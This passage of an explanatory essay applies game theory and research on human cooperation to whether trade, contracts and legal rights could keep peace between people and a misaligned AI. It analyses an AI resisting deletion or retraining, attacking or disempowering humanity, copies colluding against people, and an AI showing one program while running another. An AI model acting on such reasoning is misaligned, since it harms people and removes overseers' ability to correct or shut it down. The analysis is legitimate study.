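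When Knight and colleagues gave every move in the second tournament a 1% chance of flipping, average cooperation fell from 75% to 65% and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten. They caution that this is not a fair test of the old programs, since many entrants would have planned for errors if they had known about them. For people and AI, the risk is that one side mistakes an accident or a software fault for a deliberate breach. If that side were playing grim trigger, it would never cooperate again.

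### Extortion

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can force the other to accept an unequal share. For decades before that, the repeated game had seemed to reward fairness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The extortioner looks only at the previous round and cooperates with the following probabilities:

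| Previous round | Probability that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 7/8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 7/16 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 3/8 |
| Both defected | 0 |

With these numbers, the extortioner's average gain above the mutual-defection payoff of 1 is twice the partner's in the long run, whatever the partner does. If the partner always defects, both end up with about 1. Anything the partner does to raise its own score raises the extortioner's by twice as much. The partner's best reply is to cooperate in every round. There are then three rounds of mutual cooperation for every round in which the extortioner alone defects, so the partner averages 2.25 and the extortioner 3.5.

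A partner that only learns what raises its own score will eventually give in to an extortioner. One that understands the extortion can refuse to cooperate until it gets better terms, though refusing lowers both players' scores. Press and Dyson compare this to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing.

People often refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against a computer program, without telling them what their opponent was. Some programs were extortionate, and others were generous, meaning they were designed to encourage cooperation but not to come out ahead. The students cooperated in 34% of rounds against extortioners and 68% against generous programs, although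 the financial incentive to cooperate was similar. The extortioners beat their opponents but earned less than the generous programs, about 19 to 21 cents per round compared with about 24. By cooperating less with extortioners, the students gave up money to punish unfairness.

Extortion also does badly when successful strategies spread through a population, because extortioners meet each other more often. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) explains that two extortioners hold each other down to the mutual-defection payoff. According to *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013), generous strategies can replace uncooperative ones from the same mathematical family in all but the smallest populations.

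That is only partly reassuring for people dealing with AIs. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* finds that extortion is much more successful when the two players come from separate populations, as people and AIs would, because extortioners then do not have to play each other. It also finds that an extortioner can succeed by changing its strategy more slowly than its partner does, or by being stubborn, and developers could build an AI that never gives in. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) finds that zero-determinant strategies, which include extortion, can also last if they recognise each other, as copies of an AI might easily do, and so treat their own kind differently.

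An agent can be both cooperative and hard to exploit. In *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, Murase and Baek (2020) searched exhaustively through a class of strategies and found some that establish mutual cooperation with a willing partner and never let any partner get a higher payoff than the agent using them.

### The folk theorem

Extortion is one example of a much more general result, the folk theorem. If players are patient enough, almost any division of the gains can be stable, as long as it is feasible and gives every player more than it could guarantee itself alone. The theorem got its name because game theorists in the 1950s knew it before anyone published it.

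In the prisoner's dilemma above, each player can guarantee itself 1 per round by always defecting. Suppose A and B both cooperate in odd rounds, and in even rounds A defects while B cooperates. A averages 4 and B averages 1.5. If either departs from this pattern, both defect forever. B is exploited, but 1.5 is better than 1, so if δ is at least about 0.84, B has no reason to deviate and the arrangement is a Nash equilibrium. It is unfair, and it is also wasteful because the players together average 5.5 per round when full cooperation would give them 6.

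"Stable" therefore means only that nobody gains by changing only their own behaviour. A stable arrangement between people and an AI could leave people barely better off than conflict would. The theorem also leaves out anyone outside the game, so two AIs could have a stable agreement to exploit people.

### What stable cooperation needs

Cooperation through repetition has four requirements, and it can fail if any one of them is missing.

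| Requirement | Why it matters | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A defector has future cooperation to lose | A known end, or one chance to take everything |
| Patience | Later losses weigh against an immediate gain | An urgent goal, or a high risk of shutdown or replacement |
| Detection of cheating | Punishment follows defection | Secret actions, frequent errors, or uncertainty about who was responsible |
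| Ability to punish | Defection has a cost | A defector that does just as well alone, or that nobody can hurt |

Detection and patience can partly make up for each other. Suppose B uses grim trigger but notices a defection only with probability q. Defecting is then less risky, so cooperation requires δ ≥ 1/(1 + q). The threshold is 0.5, as before, if B notices every defection, and rises to 0.8 if B notices only one in four.

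Weak punishment has a similar effect. In the original calculation, A gets 1 per round once B stops cooperating. If A can get 2.5 on its own, the threshold becomes (5 − 3)/(5 − 2.5) = 0.8. If A can get 3 on its own, refusing to cooperate with it is no punishment, and it will defect however patient it is. The threshold would rise in this way for an AI that learned to do without people, even if its goal stayed the same.

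These requirements also mean that developers may unintentionally affect an AI's incentives. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month, and does not care what happens afterwards, has little reason to protect its reputation.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Software may have another way to cooperate that works even in a single round. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a game in which each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses a move. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

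In a prisoner's dilemma where each player submits a program that can read the other's code, one simple program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets a payoff of 3. If one player submits a different program, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1, so neither player has a reason to switch.

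CliqueBot is very fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two such programs will defect against each other if their code differs by even a comment, which has no effect on how a program behaves. The programs also can't simulate each other to see what the other will do, because the simulated program would have to simulate the first one, and neither simulation would ever finish.

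FairBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues describe, instead looks for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other even though each one's decision depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. The theorem states that, for any statement P, a proof system that can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" can also prove P.

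For two FairBots, A and B, the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose there were a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. A would find the proof that B cooperates, so A would cooperate. B would cooperate for the same reason.
3. Anyone can verify steps 1 and 2 from the code. The proof system can therefore prove "if there is a proof that both cooperate, then both cooperate".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove that both cooperate.
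5. Each program finds this proof and cooperates.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the same derivation and notes that it requires a sound proof system, meaning one that proves only true statements. If the system is sound, no program can exploit FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A practical version would search only for proofs up to a maximum length, and Barasz and colleagues explain that the argument still works if this limit is high enough. FairBot also cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages.

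Barasz and colleagues see one fault in FairBot: it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, when it could get 5 by defecting. They propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. The table shows what each program on the left earns against each program along the top.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
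|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CliqueBot | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against every program in the table, and it exploits the one that always cooperates. An AI that reasoned like PrudentBot would cooperate with people only if it could prove that they would cooperate with it but not with a defector. People cannot give an AI source code to use in such a proof. Sharing source code could therefore help AIs cooperate with each other without helping them cooperate with people.

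### Copies and near-copies

Two copies of the same AI may not need to exchange code, since each already knows a lot about how the other thinks. According to the superrational argument, a player who expects its copy to make the same choice should cooperate. The copies do not have to be perfect. Suppose the other player makes the same choice with probability r, whichever choice that is. The expected payoff is then 3r for cooperating and 5(1 − r) + r, or 5 − 4r, for defecting. Cooperating is better if r is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

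This calculation treats a player's own choice as evidence of what the other player will do. Critics of superrationality reject this even when the players are perfect copies, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers remain divided.

FairBot avoids much of this dispute because it acts on a proof of what the other program will do, so it does not have to treat its own choice as evidence. It can also cooperate with programs that differ from it, which matters because copies of an AI may not stay identical. If a company trained one copy further, CliqueBot's test would fail, even if the extra training had nothing to do with cooperation.

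### Limits of open code

FairBot is a short program with a clear rule, whereas a modern AI's behaviour depends on billions of numbers in a neural network, and nobody knows how to prove in general what such a network will do. *Parametric Open Source Games* (2026) extends the theory towards these networks. Each player chooses a list of numbers, and a smooth mathematical function turns both players' lists into behaviour. The paper proves that equilibria exist under certain conditions and connects the theory to how neural networks learn, by small adjustments to their numbers. It does not give one AI a way to work out another's intentions from its network.

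Reading an AI's program is useful only if that program is the one that will run. A misaligned AI could display FairBot and then run a program that always defects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same problem about people who reveal their intentions, since others have little reason to believe someone who would gain by acting differently. For AIs, solving this problem requires a way to check which program a computer is actually running.

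Open code doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because program games also have folk theorems. Two programs that always defect are in equilibrium, and so are two programs that carry out an unfair deal. For example, A's program could defect at random half the time if B submits a particular program that always cooperates with it, and defect every time otherwise. B would average 1.5 by submitting that program and at most 1 by submitting any other. If B's program likewise defects against any other program A might submit, A has no reason to change either.

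### Language models that write and read strategies

Large language models can read and write programs, so researchers can try these games in practice. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, first tested whether models could understand a strategy from its code. They showed the models 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84% of the time when they replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings.

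They then had agents based on the Chinese model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, the agents could read the code their opponent had used in the previous stage, then wrote new programs, which played a ten-round game. The researchers told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

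The agents adapted to each other. After the first stage, only about 10% of new programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents soon stopped analysing the opponent's code during play and settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the other player's past moves. Agents instructed to deceive did not do much better than their opponents, and cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to exploitation.

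Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the resulting payoffs to simulate a population in which more successful types of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. The same model, with the same access to code, also played a game where players collect coins on a grid and can gain one point by taking a coin that deducts two from the other player. In that game, agents that simply maximised their own payoff took over, whatever the starting mixture.

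The agents in these experiments had ideal conditions because they could always see each other's real code. In an earlier experiment with a different kind of AI, which learned by trial and error, transparency did not lead to cooperation. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also studied only two players at a time. They suggest adding more, partly to test whether two agents that can read each other's code would join forces against a third.

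## What does human cooperation show?

Game theory explains when self-interested agents could cooperate, but most of the evidence on when they do comes from people. Billions of people with conflicting goals trade, keep contracts and obey laws, and the hopeful view of AI is modelled on them. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest that the gains from ordinary commerce may explain why countries that depend on each other economically are less likely to go to war. They also point to corporations, which can own property and sign contracts even though they are not human and pursue their own goals.

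How well the analogy between people and AIs holds depends on why people cooperate. An AI could share a merchant's interest in future trade, but it has no family, and the threat of prison may not deter it.

### Why people cooperate

The oldest reason people cooperate is kinship. Genes that lead people to help their relatives can spread, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. According to a rule that the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964, evolution favours helping a relative if rb > c, where r is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins), b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the cost to the helper. In an experiment that Madsen and colleagues published in 2007, volunteers held a painful half-squat against a wall to earn money for a particular relative, and tended to hold it longer for closer relatives.

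Kinship cannot explain why strangers cooperate. Direct reciprocity, the logic of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, explains some of their cooperation. Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested how much it explains in an experiment with 112 students in Zurich. In each round, every member of a group of four received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left its contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. Each student ended the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if nobody contributed.

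The students knew the game would last ten rounds. Groups that stayed together contributed 7.5 tokens per person on average, compared with 3.7 in groups whose members changed at random every round. Meeting the same people again seems to have raised contributions, but they shrank towards the end in both kinds of group.

In another version, students saw what each group member had contributed and could pay to punish them. One punishment point cost one token and cut the target's earnings for that round by 10%, and further points cost progressively more. Purely selfish students would never have paid for this, least of all in the last round. The table shows the average contributions.

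| | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| Changing groups, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Students punished group members who contributed less than the others, and punished them more the further they fell short. In the groups that stayed together, 89% of punishments of students who had held something back led them to contribute more in the next round. Students still cooperated in the last round, when they had no future cooperation to lose. Potential free-riders apparently expected, correctly, that others would punish them even at a loss to themselves. *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies* finds that willingness to punish at a loss varies between populations and tends to be greater where people are more altruistic.

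Punishment can also leave a group poorer. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (Alsobay, Rand and colleagues, 2025) reports on games of this kind played by 7,100 participants under 360 sets of conditions. In the first wave, the option to punish raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had. But it lowered average earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 is what players earn if nobody contributes and 1 is what they earn if everybody contributes everything. In a second wave, the effect on earnings ranged from a 44% fall to a 29% rise, depending on the conditions. The best predictor of the effect was whether players could talk to each other.

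People also cooperate to protect their reputation. In indirect reciprocity, someone who cheats one person loses the cooperation of others. The economic historian Avner Greif studied this in the letters of the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily have stolen the goods. The merchants shared news about their agents, and by Greif's account they all refused to hire anyone who had cheated one of them. When a merchant accused an agent in Jerusalem of embezzlement around 1055, traders as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with the agent. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie dispute Greif's account and argue that the traders also relied on courts.

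Institutions add explicit rules and people to enforce them. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom collected cases of communities that had managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries, often without much help from the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 forbade villagers to send more cows to the common pasture than they could feed over the winter. A local official fined anyone who broke the rule and kept half the money, which gave him a good reason to enforce it. In laboratory games that Ostrom ran with James Walker and Roy Gardner, groups that could talk and chose their own system of fines reached about 90% of the highest possible earnings, even after paying for the fines.

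### When trade protects a minority

Salib and Goldstein's argument relies on the old idea that people who trade with each other have less reason to fight. Yet mobs and governments have often attacked minorities that lived by trade, such as the Chinese in Indonesia, South Asians in East Africa and Jews in Europe. *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (Jha, 2013) uses the history of South Asian towns to examine when trade leads to lasting peace.

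Jha argues that each group has to offer something that the other can neither seize nor copy, and that the groups need a peaceful way to share the gains. If a strong local and an outsider sell the same thing, the local can attack the outsider to take their property and get rid of a competitor. But if the outsider supplies something that locals need and cannot produce, driving the outsider away makes it scarcer and more expensive.

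Medieval ports on the Indian Ocean met both conditions. The pilgrimage to Mecca supported the world's largest textile market, and Muslims had far better access to it than Hindus. Hindus could not steal the Muslims' trading network or build one on that scale. Almost any Muslim could enter the trade, so Muslim merchants competed with each other and some of the profit went to their Hindu partners. In 1026 a Muslim army sacked the Hindu pilgrimage centre of Somnath and killed many of its inhabitants. In 1262 the authorities of the rebuilt temple nevertheless granted land to a Muslim merchant so that he would settle in the neighbouring port.

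Between 1850 and 1950, these medieval ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots than other towns, although Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the trade about two centuries earlier. The ports were also poorer and more ethnically mixed than similar towns, and both traits usually go with more violence. Jha finds the same pattern in towns that became ports because the coastline sheltered ships from storms, which suggests that merchants hadn't simply settled where people were already tolerant. Ports whose harbours later silted up remained unusually peaceful, while modern ports show no such effect.

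Jha concludes that trade created institutions that outlasted it. The Bohras, a community of Muslim traders, still tend to work in trades that their Hindu neighbours avoid, and they pay for clinics that also serve non-Muslims. Such institutions reduce violence but do not rule it out. *Unfinished Business* (Jha, 2013) finds that towns in the Indian state of Gujarat were more prone to ethnic riots if the preceding state election had been close there, but that this effect was weaker in towns that had been medieval ports.

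The condition about copying is the harder one for people and AI to meet. An AI that learns to do what people do becomes their competitor, and human skills then give no more protection than a trade route that anyone can use. Jha's data give reason to worry about such competition. In inland towns, where Hindu and Muslim craftsmen competed for the same patrons, a tradition of skilled crafts was associated with more violence in later centuries.

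Trade may also work by changing how people think about conflict. Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, recruited 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the 2015 election and randomly assigned most of them Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth $50 or $100, which they could trade for up to seven weeks. Participants answered political questions in a separate survey so that they would not connect the questions with the assets. Those given assets were 4 to 5 percentage points less likely than the control group to vote for parties sceptical of peace talks and 4 to 6 points more likely to vote for parties that wanted to restart them. The effect on voting intentions persisted a year later.

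Participants whose holdings ended before election day changed their votes at least as much as those who still held assets, so narrow self-interest does not explain the result. Participants seem to have learned that conflict was worse for Israel's economy than they had thought. Israelis who took part in the stock market also became about 6 percentage points more likely to say they trust people in general, according to *Financial market exposure increases generalized trust*.

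This study measured votes and attitudes, which are only indirect evidence about violence. The mechanism would also do little to restrain a capable AI, which would presumably have already worked out what it would lose in a conflict. But it could restrain people, who might be less willing to attack an AI if they had a share in what it produced.

### Trade between states

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether trade prevents wars. The effect is hard to isolate because wars interrupt trade, and neighbours both trade more and fight more. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade*, address this problem with data from 1962 to 2014 on the falling cost of air transport. Aviation helped some pairs of countries much more than others, for reasons unrelated to their politics. The sea route from Lithuania to Iraq is about 14,000 kilometres and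 the direct air route less than 3,000, whereas ships between Germany and Norway already took a short route. According to *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War*, an article one of the researchers co-wrote for the Washington think tank CSIS, doubling the trade between two countries lowered the probability of military conflict between them by about 30%.

That result concerns trade between two potential enemies, and their trade with other countries may have the opposite effect. *Make Trade not War?* (Martin, Mayer and Thoenig, 2007) builds on Fearon's point that private information can prevent a deal. In its model, two countries that trade with each other have more to lose from a war, but a country that can buy the same goods elsewhere loses less when it fights one of its suppliers. In data for 1950 to 2000, trade between two countries lowered their risk of conflict, while openness to the rest of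 the world raised it. Martin and colleagues estimate that thirty years of globalisation had increased the risk of conflict between countries less than 1,000 kilometres apart by around 20% overall.

If this finding carries over to AI, each additional AI that can supply what people supply makes peace with people less secure. But an analysis from the Cato Institute suggests that global openness can also discourage conflict, because other countries prefer to do business with peaceful partners. This would only work among AIs if the others cared, or at least worried, about how one of them treats people.

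Other research finds further limits to trade's calming effect. *Microchips and sneakers* argues that the effect can fade when trade makes the weaker state more powerful, a version of the problem of shifting power. Trade also creates dependence that the stronger side can exploit. *The Fragmentation Paradox* (Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, 2025) finds that a country which reduces its dependence on a rival needs to concede less to keep the peace, but may face a higher risk of escalation because both have less reason for restraint. War also does not always end trade, and an aggressor that expects to keep its customers has less to lose by fighting. *Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* points out that Britain kept trading with its enemies in the First World War until 1 October 1918, six weeks before the armistice.

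### Cooperation against outsiders

The abilities that let people live together in large groups have also made them far more dangerous to outsiders. In 2007 Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed that generosity within groups and hostility between them evolved together. They simulated small groups, like those of early humans, whose members inherited two traits. Each member was either an altruist, who helped the group even at their own disadvantage, or selfish, and was either tolerant of other groups or "parochial", meaning hostile to them. Tolerant members benefited from peaceful contact with outsiders. When two groups fought, the parochial altruists did the fighting, and the group with more of them usually won and replaced some of the losers with its own descendants.

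In the simulation, neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could spread by itself. Altruists lost out to the selfish members of their own group, and hostile members gave up the benefits of peaceful contact with other groups. The two traits could spread together because groups with many parochial altruists, who had both traits, won wars. The simulated populations spent most of their time either with many parochial altruists and frequent wars, or with mostly selfish, tolerant members and little fighting. A simulation can show only that human altruism could have evolved this way, and researchers disagree about how common war was in prehistory.

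Recorded history offers more direct evidence that cooperation helps conquerors. When Hernán Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about a thousand Spanish soldiers and tens of thousands of allies from peoples who wanted to be free of Aztec rule. The English East India Company began as a trading firm and took over much of India with an army made up mostly of Indian soldiers. These conquerors found local partners who had sensible reasons to cooperate at the time, and whose help made seizure more likely to succeed as an alternative to trade. Many of the partners' descendants lived under foreign rule.

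Good relations between two groups do not protect them from a third. Hindus and Muslims had been trading in the Indian Ocean ports for centuries when the Portuguese found a sea route there in 1498. According to Jha, the Portuguese destroyed the commerce of several important ports, often by blockading them.

### How people treat other species

Other animals have had even less protection. People hunt, farm and build together on a scale that no other large animal matches. In 2018 Bar-On, Phillips and Milo estimated that livestock made up about 60% of all mammals by weight, people about 36% and wild mammals only 4%. The animals that do best in numbers are the ones people find useful, and people decide how those animals live and when they die.

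Brennan-Marquez draws a more hopeful conclusion from biology. He argues that powerful agents with different goals usually don't destroy or subjugate each other, but settle into one of three other arrangements. In mutualism, both sides benefit. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, apparently because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys make it easier to catch rodents. People protect bees, which they could wipe out, because bees pollinate crops. In avoidance, each side finds it easier to keep away from the other, as swimmers do with jellyfish. The most common arrangement is indifference, such as people's towards most plankton.

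He expects this pattern to roughly hold as intelligence increases. A more capable AI would find it easier to destroy people, but also easier to avoid them or work with them. The main reason people do not employ ants is that they cannot explain to an ant what they want. An AI could talk to people, so it might find uses for them that no species has found for another.

This argument usefully corrects the assumption that the strong always destroy the weak, but it does not show that people would be safe. Much of the hopeful evidence concerns plankton and jellyfish, which live where people mostly do not. Humanity is more like the wolves, forest animals and others that occupied land people wanted, because an AI could use humanity's land, energy and computers. Brennan-Marquez accepts that indifference has been very bad for many rainforest species. Intelligence also makes every option easier, but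 not necessarily by the same amount. For example, a machine that can make its own pollinators no longer needs bees.

He also sets a low standard for a tolerable outcome. He counts some forms of domestication as acceptable, such as that of Bengal cats, which no longer have to look for food. A future in which AIs kept people comfortable but made all the important decisions could still be an existential catastrophe in Carlsmith's sense.

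### What would carry over to AIs

AIs are not related to people, so kinship gives them no reason to help us, but copies of the same AI may have something like kinship with each other. Identical twins have a relatedness of 1, so Hamilton's rule favours any help that benefits the twin more than it harms the helper. Evolution has not given AIs feelings for their copies, but copies that share a goal would not need such feelings to cooperate. Machines could therefore have the kind of bond that makes human families cooperate, but only with each other.

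Copying could make reputation either a weaker or a stronger check on cheating. An AI that has cheated could return under another name, whereas the Maghribi traders knew which man in Jerusalem to avoid. But if a thousand copies run the same program, fraud by one is evidence about all of them. Customers could drop them all at once, so each copy would have more at stake in a single deal than a human merchant has. This threat deters fraud only if customers can tell which program they are dealing with and have an alternative.

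A fine can deter an AI that has no feelings, as long as the AI owns something it could otherwise use for its goal. But an AI without property has nothing to pay with, and Salib and Goldstein point out that a misaligned AI may already expect its developers to switch it off, in which case further threats add little. People would be as willing to punish an AI as they are to punish each other. An AI that understood people would expect them to strike back even at a loss to themselves, as the students in Zurich did, and this makes their threats more believable than those of a purely calculating opponent.

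Much everyday honesty comes from upbringing. People who learned as children not to steal rarely work out their chances of getting caught. AIs have no childhood, but language models may adopt some human norms from the enormous amounts of human writing that developers train them on. They may instead learn only to talk like people who hold those norms, and the two are hard to tell apart from the outside. Institutions face a similar difficulty. The official in Törbel could see a cow and knew whose it was, but an inspector of AIs may not understand what the systems are doing.

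Most of these mechanisms also developed between people who could hurt each other, and Hobbes and Hume both treated rough equality of strength as important in explaining why people keep the peace. In Zurich, any student could reduce another's earnings. When Fehr and Gächter removed that power from the groups with changing members, 75% of the students contributed nothing in the last round.

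## Could trade and law keep the peace between people and a misaligned AI?

Today an AI cannot own money, sign a binding contract or sue anyone. People therefore cannot pay it for behaving well or fine it for behaving badly, as they can a person or a company. Salib and Goldstein argue that this pushes people and a misaligned AI towards war, and that a few ordinary legal rights for AIs could make peace the better choice for both.

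The argument uses a game with two players, people and AIs. The AIs are moderately powerful, so they would have some chance of winning a war against people but would risk heavy losses.

### Why both sides would attack

Under current law an AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company may alter or delete it. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do this to misaligned AIs, because a system that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%. Deletion or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its goal, so it has a reason to resist. The police and the government would then side with the company, which gives the AI a reason to disable anyone who might intervene, possibly all of humanity. Everyone therefore shares the risk of retaliation, although the company gets the benefit of shutting the AI down.

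Salib and Goldstein call this situation the "state of nature", the philosophers' term for life without law. Each side can attack the other or ignore it. For people, attacking includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. For the AI, attacking means doing anything that would stop people from pursuing their goals. A limited attack would invite a counterattack, so an attacker tries to disempower its opponent permanently. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first.

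| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores people | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

These numbers reflect four assumptions. A successful attacker gains the resources its victim would have used. Attacks use up resources and may fail. Attacking is better than having to defend. Finally, a war in which both sides attack destroys more than a one-sided attack does.

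Whatever people do, the AI gets more by attacking. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they ignore it, and 1,000 instead of nothing if they attack. People face the same choice, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and each gets 1,000.

Threatening the AI with punishment would not help, since it already expects people to destroy it if they can. *Against Coercion* (2026) makes a related point with a thought experiment in which the reader wakes up as a highly intelligent being whose designers threaten to destroy it unless it adopts their values. A person would naturally react with mistrust. An AI may not, but in the game it has a reason to attack even without feelings.

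Salib and Goldstein assume that people and a misaligned AI face a prisoner's dilemma. They acknowledge that other games could describe the situation, and chose this one partly because it is the hardest to escape. A remedy that works here might also work in easier cases, but the model cannot establish that war would happen without it.

### Why a promise not to harm AIs is not enough

An obvious remedy is to protect AIs from the worst treatment by giving them a right not to be deleted or reprogrammed. People could still make an AI work for them nearly all the time. Salib and Goldstein model this by replacing people's option to attack the AI with an option to exploit it. The AI can then obey or resist.

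| | People exploit the AI | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI obeys | 1,500, 3,500 | 3,000, 3,000 |

The AI now gets 1,500 by obeying people who exploit it and only 1,000 by attacking them. People get 3,500 by exploiting an obedient AI and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Exploitation and obedience are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and both sides do better than in a war. But this peace depends on people exploiting the AI. If they let it pursue its own goals instead, it could get 5,000 by attacking them.

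The arrangement is also fragile. In effect, people take the 5,000 they would have got by destroying an AI that did not fight back, and give the AI 1,500 of it. The AI obeys only if it receives more than 1,000, and people prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000, so the transfer must be between 1,000 and 2,000.

If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but people would have to give the AI both more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. Nobody can estimate the cost of war precisely, and a modest change in it removes the peaceful solution.

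Even when a suitable transfer exists, the AI may not believe that people will keep making it. Everything the AI receives comes from people, so they always have a reason to revoke its right to the transfer. They have an even stronger reason if they expect the AI to become more powerful, because of the commitment problem that arises when power shifts. An AI that expects people to break the promise eventually is back in the state of nature and has a reason to attack first.

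### How contracts change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. A trade can benefit both sides, unlike a promise to spare an AI. Suppose goods are worth 1 to a seller and 6 to a buyer. If the buyer pays 3, the seller gains 2 and the buyer gains 3.

Without enforceable contracts, this sale is a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. The buyer would like to take the goods without paying, and the seller would like to take the money without delivering. With a contract, the victim can sue, and the court makes the other side pay compensation and legal costs. The payoffs then look like this:

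| | Seller delivers | Seller does not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Buyer does not pay | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does better by keeping its word, whatever the other does. For example, an AI could design a vaccine in exchange for computing power, then use it for a goal people do not share.

Courts could not enforce a simple contract between people and the AI not to attack each other, because if either side broke it and won, no court would be left to punish the winner. Thompson's *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* describes people and AI without an outside enforcer as living in a world without a state. Courts can enforce small trades, however, and each one gives both sides another reason to keep the peace.

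In each round of the full game, a player can trade or attack. A trade gives each side 3 and lets the game continue. An attack on a side that is still trading gives the attacker 5,000 and ends the game. Since 1,667 trades are worth 5,001, Salib and Goldstein argue that neither side gains by attacking if both expect to trade at least that often.

An AI's right to make contracts would be useless without the other two rights. If it couldn't own property, people could take its earnings at once, and if they could destroy it with impunity, their offers would amount to threats. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which targeted the richest Jewish merchants because it could extort their wealth. The merchants' right to trade was of little use when an official could imprison them and take everything they owned.

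Giving AIs some of the rights humans have would make them more dangerous. Salib and Goldstein would not let AIs improve or copy themselves freely, since either could suddenly change the balance of power. They also oppose broad privacy rights for AIs, because people need to know an AI's strength in order to bargain with it. They make no firm prediction about the right to vote, but point out that foreign companies can rely on their contracts in many countries where they can't vote.

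### How patient the AI has to be

In the calculation that gives the figure of 1,667 trades, a gain in the distant future counts as much as the same gain today. Salib and Goldstein say in a footnote that discounting the future would generally just mean cooperation needs more rounds, but that is true only up to a point.

With a discount factor δ, endless trade is worth 3/(1 − δ). It beats an attack only if

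3/(1 − δ) > 5,000

which means that δ must be above 0.9994. If δ is 0.9995, trade overtakes the attack after 3,583 rounds instead of 1,667. But if δ is 0.999, all future trades together are worth only 3,000, and no number of additional rounds will make them worth 5,000.

For a perfectly patient AI, a threshold of 0.9994 means the chance of the relationship ending before the next trade must be below 0.06%. If the two sides trade once a day, the AI needs to believe there is at least an 80% chance that they will still be trading in a year. AI companies often replace their models within a year or two, so an AI that expects to be replaced that soon could have reason to attack.

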